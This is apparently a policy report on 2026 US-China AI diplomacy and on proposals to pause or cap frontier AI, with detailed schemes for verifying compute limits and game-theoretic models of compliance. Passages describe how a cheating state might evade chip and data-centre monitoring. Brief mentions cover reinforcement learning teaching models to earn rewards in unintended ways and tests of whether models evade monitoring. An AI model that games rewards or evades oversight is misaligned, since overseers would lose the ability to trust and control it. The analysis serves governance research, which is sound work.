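The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in a CNBC interview that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times quotes him describing this in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

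The first promise would cover even a single drone choosing a single truck, and would rule out most autonomous weapons. The last would let a general order an offensive and then leave the choice of every target to software. Bessent probably meant the narrower promise, since he used "major" twice and his government is spending heavily on autonomous weapons.

Even the broad version depends on what "involved" means. The American armed forces would have kept this promise at Minab and with the Chinese ship. A rule requiring the person involved to have enough time and information to refuse would have been more useful, but much harder to agree on.

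China's published account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions, and Xi had said much the same in September. He has no obvious reason to object to Bessent's description, but until Beijing confirms it, nobody can hold China to more than its own text. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

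At a press conference that day, Trump also promised that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The promise was still a change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

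### The declaration on nuclear war

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", at the first meeting between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. All three governments published nearly identical texts, which differ mainly in the order of the names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). This makes the declaration the best documented result of the month.

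Ronald Reagan said in 1984 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the phrase in Geneva the following year. The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, in a statement that the Russian news agency TASS published in full. They also said their missiles were not aimed at one another and promised to strengthen their safeguards against unauthorised or unintended launches. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and was soon making nuclear threats.

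The three leaders set no date, place or format for their promised talks on nuclear risks. Putin said afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said, "We need action on disarmament diplomacy."

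Ozimek lists the declaration's four points as nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* also mentions a looser pledge to cooperate on AI. Putin could have joined the promise of human control that Biden and Xi made in Lima. Their three countries hold more than nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and none would have had to change a weapon or a procedure to do so. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or Trump did not want to revive a Biden promise. Human control would still be an obvious subject for the dialogue on nuclear risks, if that dialogue ever meets.

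### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding.

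At the convention's review conference, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Early on 21 November, the conference compromised by giving the experts two more years to draw up an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

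Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts now have a mandate to write a text instead of discussing what one might contain. But a state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028, and by then the armies that most need the rules will have spent two more years buying weapons.

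In October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, for a resolution calling for negotiations. Such votes show how isolated the opponents are but do not bind them. The United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, when China abstained, but by 2025 it was voting against such resolutions. That year it also voted against a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep people in control of decisions on nuclear use, although Biden had affirmed much the same principle in Lima.

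China sounds more willing. It says it would support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined in a 2022 working paper by several features. These include being impossible to stop once active and continuing to learn in ways users did not expect. No sensible army would want such a weapon, so China would give up nothing by accepting the ban, which would also leave out nearly everything the PLA and the Pentagon are buying.

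The supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A treaty without them might still shame some buyers and sellers, but it would do little about the contest between the United States and China.

### Voluntary principles

Both powers have been more willing to endorse documents on civilian AI. In the UN General Assembly in 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. Both resolutions left out military uses.

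Support for principles on military AI has declined. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called REAIM, short for responsible AI in the military domain. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer document. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to put themselves at a disadvantage against an enemy.

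The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The states that endorsed it promise, among other things, to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An army that did these things would have fewer accidents, but each government judges its own compliance. An early draft contained the broad sentence about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped it from the final version.

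Britain is again seeking an international agreement on AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Such checks would go beyond anything the United States and China have accepted. The compact's first obstacle is American opposition, as Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all. Britain might get further with the disclosure of incidents, since both countries have already agreed to that in principle.

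### What the two powers will promise

| Result | In writing? | What it covers | What it leaves undefined | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Yes, in each government's summary | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Control", and software that warns or advises | No |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes, in two matching texts | Views on risks and benefits | Topics, members and how often it meets | Yes, by whether the other side turns up |
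| Incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, in two matching texts | AI incidents | "Incident", and how soon to report one | Partly, since victims notice some incidents themselves |
| Military memorandum | Promised in the Chinese text, but unfinished in late November | Crisis communication | Whether it includes AI | Partly, by whether anyone answers |
| Human involvement (November 2026) | Bessent's spoken account; China's text is more general | Major military operations | "Major" and "involved" | No |
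| Three-power declaration (November 2026) | Yes, in three nearly identical texts | Nuclear war and talks on nuclear risks | When, where and how to hold the talks | Only whether the talks happen |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Yes | An "instrument" by 2028 | Whether it will bind anyone | No means of checking yet |

The United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep doing what their armed forces mostly do already. Neither has agreed to give up a weapon or let the other inspect one. The United States refuses anything that resembles international regulation, even when its substance is close to existing US policy. China prefers to work through the UN and agree on general principles. It declines detailed commitments on military AI and will not discuss limits on its nuclear weapons while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States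 and Russia.

Both governments also agree to more in private meetings than in large ones. Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons two months after China had declined a broader version in Seoul, and Trump accepted human involvement in major operations the same month that his diplomats blocked a treaty negotiation in Geneva. One reason is that a promise between two leaders is easier to word vaguely and to drop. A better reason is that each power mainly wants to restrain the other, and a promise to 100 countries restrains the power that makes it without necessarily restraining its rival.

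People who see these steps as a foundation can point to several changes. The leaders have gone from one sentence about nuclear weapons to a broader understanding about military operations. An American administration that had no interest in AI talks with China came to want them within about 18 months. After the September summit, CBS News reported that analysts thought the steps towards cooperation were important because they set up working groups that could help stop disputes from escalating.

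So far, the two governments have mostly restarted their talks instead of building on earlier ones. The Geneva talks had no second round. Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue in May, their negotiators held a "first" one in September, the leaders established it again a week later, and Bessent presented it as new in November. None of these announcements has yet led to an agreed definition or a published telephone number.

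The criticism that such steps are an easy substitute for real limits is strongest at the UN, where about 100 governments were ready to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons but got two more years of preparation under the compromise. The criticism is weaker for steps between the United States and China, because neither government was about to accept anything stricter.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. They could put Bessent's sentence about major military operations into a joint text there without either country giving up any drones. If they do not, it will be hard to treat the sentence as more than one official's description of a conversation.

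## Could a limit on advanced AI be checked and enforced?

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has offered to let the other side count his country's chips. A binding limit on frontier AI would require that kind of access. Three proposals published since November 2025 describe what a limit might look like, and engineers have begun to design equipment to check compliance.

### Three proposals

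The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year account of what the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks the United States should do. The group released it in July 2026 and aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the bargain described in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move almost all of them to data centres that both governments could audit. Companies would keep training models there, under a ceiling that the two governments raised together. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth. In 2035, with AI about as capable as the best human experts, the two governments would stop raising the ceiling and use those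 models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

Under the plan, the pause would last about five years, because it probably could not last for decades. A political quarrel could end it, a hidden project could catch up, or better methods could let a university train a dangerous model on its own machines. Once people were certain that AI was safe, they would give it control of nuclear missiles so that it could block a reckless launch. That would reverse the promise of human control that Biden and Xi made in Lima.

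*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026; first draft November 2025) proposes a much stricter limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 20 times that many. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's models. The ban would last until superintelligence could be developed safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

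In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for much less. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where feasible. The plan has no fixed end because the right pace depends on how quickly safety research advances. Anthropic has committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company will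 do the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead as well as everyone's safety. That is a good reason for governments to set the terms, but it does little to justify keeping evaluators out of the companies until they do.

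### From a list of chips to a look inside

The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board (2025) considers compute one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI depends on it. Inspectors would have to find out whether a country is using its declared chips as it says it is, and whether it has undeclared ones.

Each government would first declare its data centres, the chips in them and their owners, much as Washington and Moscow exchanged data on their missiles under New START. Companies already keep such inventories, but no international register of AI chips exists. Inspectors could most easily catch a false declaration by comparing it with sales records. If manufacturers had delivered 1,040,000 chips and the declaration listed one million, inspectors would ask about the other 40,000. Even a gap that small would matter, because 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could exceed Scher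 and colleagues' training limit in about 18 hours.

The comparison depends on accurate sales records. A handful of companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so the records start in only a few places. American exporters already have to check who will use many of the chips they sell abroad. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that under Plan A, factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. Nobody has tested that estimate, and smugglers already get chips past American export controls.

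Engineers can also check a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that works this way. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so a cheater who extracted the key could have another machine answer for the chip.

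Satellites can already find the largest data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats the images as an independent check on what companies publish, to be used alongside other methods. The images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not the chips inside. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts, a demand that could be mistaken for a factory's. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites. Governments would probably discover a small secret site through missing chips, electricity records or an employee who talked, rather than through satellite images.

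Nuclear arms control has used inspections, but no government lets a rival into its AI data centres today. Inspectors would count chips, read serial numbers, seal cabinets and leave cameras behind. They could check a random sample without opening every rack. If an operator had tampered with 200 of its 10,000 racks, inspectors who opened 150 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

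Military sites are the hardest to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that several kinds of agreement are workable, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Military data centres would also be difficult, because the Pentagon plans to run frontier models on its top-secret networks and would be very unlikely to let Chinese officers inspect the machines. Yet an agreement that exempted military data centres would leave each side an obvious place to cheat.

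Inspectors who have counted every chip still need to know what the chips are computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes attaching a device to every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The device converts the traffic into hashes, short strings of characters that change if anyone alters the data. Inspectors keep the hashes, which do not reveal the content. Later they pick some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the original data to a protected facility that checks whether it fits the declared work. If the operator sent different data, its hash would not match. This is meant to make it impractical to send the results of secret work out through the cables, though someone could still try to carry them out on a disk.

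This system is still a research proposal. The protected facility would have to repeat some of the declared calculations, and the same calculation can give slightly different numbers on different machines. Training is harder to repeat than answering questions because each step depends on the one before. If honest work failed the check once in 1,000 times, inspectors making 10,000 checks a month would have ten false alarms to investigate. The two governments would need to agree beforehand how to tell a false alarm from a violation.

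*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that inspectors need this kind of detail because knowing a model's total training compute would not be enough. It offers a first design so that critics can look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment would take one to two years to develop. Even with a perfect record of the work, inspectors would not know what the finished model might do. Scientists can partly reconstruct how a model reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz doubt that these methods yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

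### When better methods need fewer chips

A cap on training compute limits the number of operations, but developers keep getting more from each operation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A cap of 10²⁶ would therefore have allowed most of them.

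Kaplan was answering Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a speed limit based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan's objection is that reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much more capable without changing the loss. The figures he gave for OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of a general capability index, make the point well:

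| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure or rely more on reinforcement learning, which can train models to earn rewards in unintended ways. He would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

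Anthropic would have to obey any limit, so it has an interest in which one governments choose. But outside evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its researchers guessed that the models were improving faster because AI was helping with the research.

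Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a limit on pretraining alone, but a weaker one against a cap that also counts reinforcement learning, or one set far below current practice. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to carry out that many, so exceeding the limit quickly would take many more chips. But if better methods cut the compute needed by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre because an idea for a better training method can fit in a notebook.

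Plan A instead makes research open to both countries. Neither could then surprise the other with a secret discovery, but a hidden project could use every published improvement. The plan therefore relies more on adding chips than on inventing better methods, because a hidden project could not copy a data centre.

### An agreement with a clock

More chips also shorten the time a country has to respond to cheating. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI systems. They keep doing safety research, and their stock of compute keeps growing.

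The follower can advance through its own research or by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it adds less and less as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. Let *u* be the progress that comes from copying divided by the progress that comes from the follower's own research, at the moment the leader stops. In the simplest version of the model,

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

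If *u* is 3.9, the answer is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. Gan assumed both the six months and the 12, taking them from the AI Futures Project, and calculated how much copying they would imply.

In the full model, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating at month 24 has 16 times as much compute as it had at the start. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so its own research is four times as fast. It can catch the paused leader in 5.74 months instead of 12, although the gap between their declared models has not changed. These 5.74 months are the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the violation and restart before it loses its lead.

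Gan then asks when both countries would choose to keep the agreement. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both would cheat. Monitoring would uncover a violation at an average rate of *m* per month. If the window lasts *w* months, the chance of discovering the violation in time is 1 − exp(−*mw*). If it is discovered in time, the other country restarts its programme, both race, and each gets 1.

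Two conditions have to hold:

- **Deterrence:** cheating must pay no more than complying. This requires a 32% chance of discovery in time, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. In terms of monitoring, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383.
- **Participation:** monitoring must cost no more than the agreement is worth. Compliance is worth 1.5 more than racing, and each country pays 27 × *m*, so *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. That is about one discovery every 18 months.

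Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months long (0.383 ÷ 0.0556). The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Value of complying, after paying for enough monitoring | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1 |

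At month 24 the two countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The agreement lasts longer if they also commit to the same safety research and verify it. In Gan's example this reduces the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which makes compliance more valuable and extends cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

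The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The date when cooperation fails depends most on how fast compute grows and how much monitoring costs. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation fails at month 10.9, and if monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement can begin. If restarting takes a month longer, cooperation fails earlier, at month 14.8. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up from the start, so the two could not agree at the original monitoring cost. China's shortage of chips, which makes Beijing suspicious of a freeze, would therefore make a freeze easier to sustain.

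The result also depends on the assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival's models surpass its own paused ones. In Gan's own scenario, a leader that waited out the full pause would fall behind but still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower gains little by cheating.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which racing brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart, so its threat isn't believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but the time available to respond keeps shrinking, which ends cooperation at month 10.4.

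Negotiators could stop the window from shrinking by adding a term that bars both countries from increasing their compute during the pause. Plan A instead calls for more data centres during a pause meant to last 60 months. It would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example, or audits good enough to stop a cheater from using its declared chips.

### Slowing down alone

The leading country can pause without anyone's consent. In Gan's model, a six-month lead allows a 12-month halt, whereas Amodei's rule limits any slowdown to the length of the lead. The model allows the extra time because the follower has less to copy during a pause, so that time would disappear if Chinese developers made most of their progress themselves.

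A pause by the leader reduces the risk much more if it uses the time for safety research. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader stops for 12 months and puts its research compute into safety, but only to 71% if it uses the compute to serve customers. A 12-month pause by both countries is only slightly better than a lone pause with safety research, at 27%, but two countries that have stopped together can extend the pause. After 24 months, the chance is 7%.

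All these percentages assume that the danger ends for both countries once either completes its programme. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also finishes, a pause by one country alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. An American pause would then mostly reduce the danger from American models.

Slowing down can also increase the danger. In one model, a rule that capped the leader's monthly risk would lower the danger from its own AI systems from 75% to 65%, but raise the combined danger from both countries from 80% to 97%. The leader would slow down most near the end, when its systems were most powerful, and the follower would catch up having done less safety research. The model is too rough to predict these figures, but the mechanism is a good reason to take extra time early.

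Better security would extend the time available. In this example, halving the rate at which the follower can copy the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Protecting American methods from theft therefore delays China more than restricting its compute. Gan does not count the cost of either policy.

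A single company has less room to pause than a country does, because other American companies are close behind it. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express, and reportedly put its largest planned training run on hold while it prepared new safeguards. Such pauses are useful for fixing a known problem, but a government would probably have to impose a year-long pause on every company at once. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but this does not show that Amodei's appeal failed, because METR's data end only weeks after the appeal.

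### Hidden chips, penalties and outsiders

The follower in Gan's model cheats with its entire programme. A real cheater would have to hide its chips, so its project would be smaller and slower. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5% of a country's chips would work at about 12% of full speed. Progress that takes 18 months at full speed would then take around 12 years. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that a project using the 1.5% of chips it expects inspectors to miss would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both calculations would greatly overstate the time needed if the hidden project found a much better method or stole one.

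Detecting a violation is useful only if it has consequences. The simplest penalty is for the other country to restart its own programme, which needs no court or permission. Finke expects reputation to be a country's main reason to comply if its rivals cannot physically stop it from breaking the deal. Reputation matters most to a country that expects to keep trading with the others. Some researchers would go further and give each side a digital key that the other's data centres need to run. Plan A includes switches that would let a rival disable new chips if the deal collapsed. It would also place some data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them with less risk of war.

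Shared off switches would make punishment quick, but they would also let a rival or a hacker shut down machines that hospitals and banks rely on. Limiting the switches to the few data centres that train the largest models would be safer. Sabotage without an agreement, of the kind MAIM relies on, would be even more dangerous than shared switches.

Other states could undermine a limit if they acquired enough chips. For now, so few countries supply the chips that the United States, China and a few partners such as Taiwan could withhold them. An outsider might build a data centre large enough to reach the cap within Finke's four-month notice period, so the members would have little time to react unless they were tracking chip sales. Excluded countries would have more reason to cooperate if they got access to the permitted models, as Plan A proposes. The offer would have to be generous, because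 they would be accepting that the United States and China rank above them.

Inspections could also expose a company's training methods or the weak points of its network. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem throughout the history of arms control. Hashes and protected facilities reduce this risk because inspectors see only the results of a check. But both governments would have to trust the equipment, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. The governments could build it jointly from simple parts, then each pick some devices at random to take apart.

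Ordinary people would notice little of this at first, because the rules would apply to data centres rather than home computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules to those that have long governed eggs and milk. The comparison becomes less convincing as training methods improve, because inspectors would have to watch universities too once a university's machines could train a dangerous model.

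### How much detection is enough?

The strongest case against a limit is that by the time it was ready, it might cover the wrong thing. The Council on Foreign Relations, discussing Anthropic's account of what a pause would take, notes that several companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The equipment for this does not exist. If it took two years to build and a treaty took another five to negotiate (the INF Treaty took seven), models would have changed greatly, and better methods would have lowered the compute that a cheater needed. The governments would also have to reverse their positions, since Trump has rejected openness with China and his science adviser has rejected international control.

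Defenders of a limit can answer that no arms control treaty has caught every violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues for combining imperfect methods so that each covers gaps in the others. If sales records, power data and informants each independently had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 78%. In Gan's example, a 32% chance is enough to deter cheating. A cheater would also have to keep thousands of chips and many employees secret for years, and could lose the whole advantage if one employee talked.

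But it takes less monitoring to deter a country from cheating than to reassure its rival. With Gan's 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that would tolerate at most a 10% chance of being beaten this way would need about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Partial detection can therefore support a limit between governments that think a temporary lead would be useful but not decisive. It offers far less to leaders who believe that losing once means permanent defeat, and those leaders have the strongest reason to race.

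A short pause on the largest training runs, with a fixed end and no growth in compute, would be the easiest limit to check. Enforcing it would not require finding every chip or controlling every new idea, because a small hidden project could achieve little in a year. Scher and colleagues' ban would be much harder to maintain for decades, and they accept that advances in AI could weaken it.

Harack points out that research and policy work now could lower the cost of verification and ease security worries later. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and many other staff at competing companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Building these tools would not oblige either country to slow down, but without them, even two governments that wanted a pause would have to trust each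 other to keep to it.
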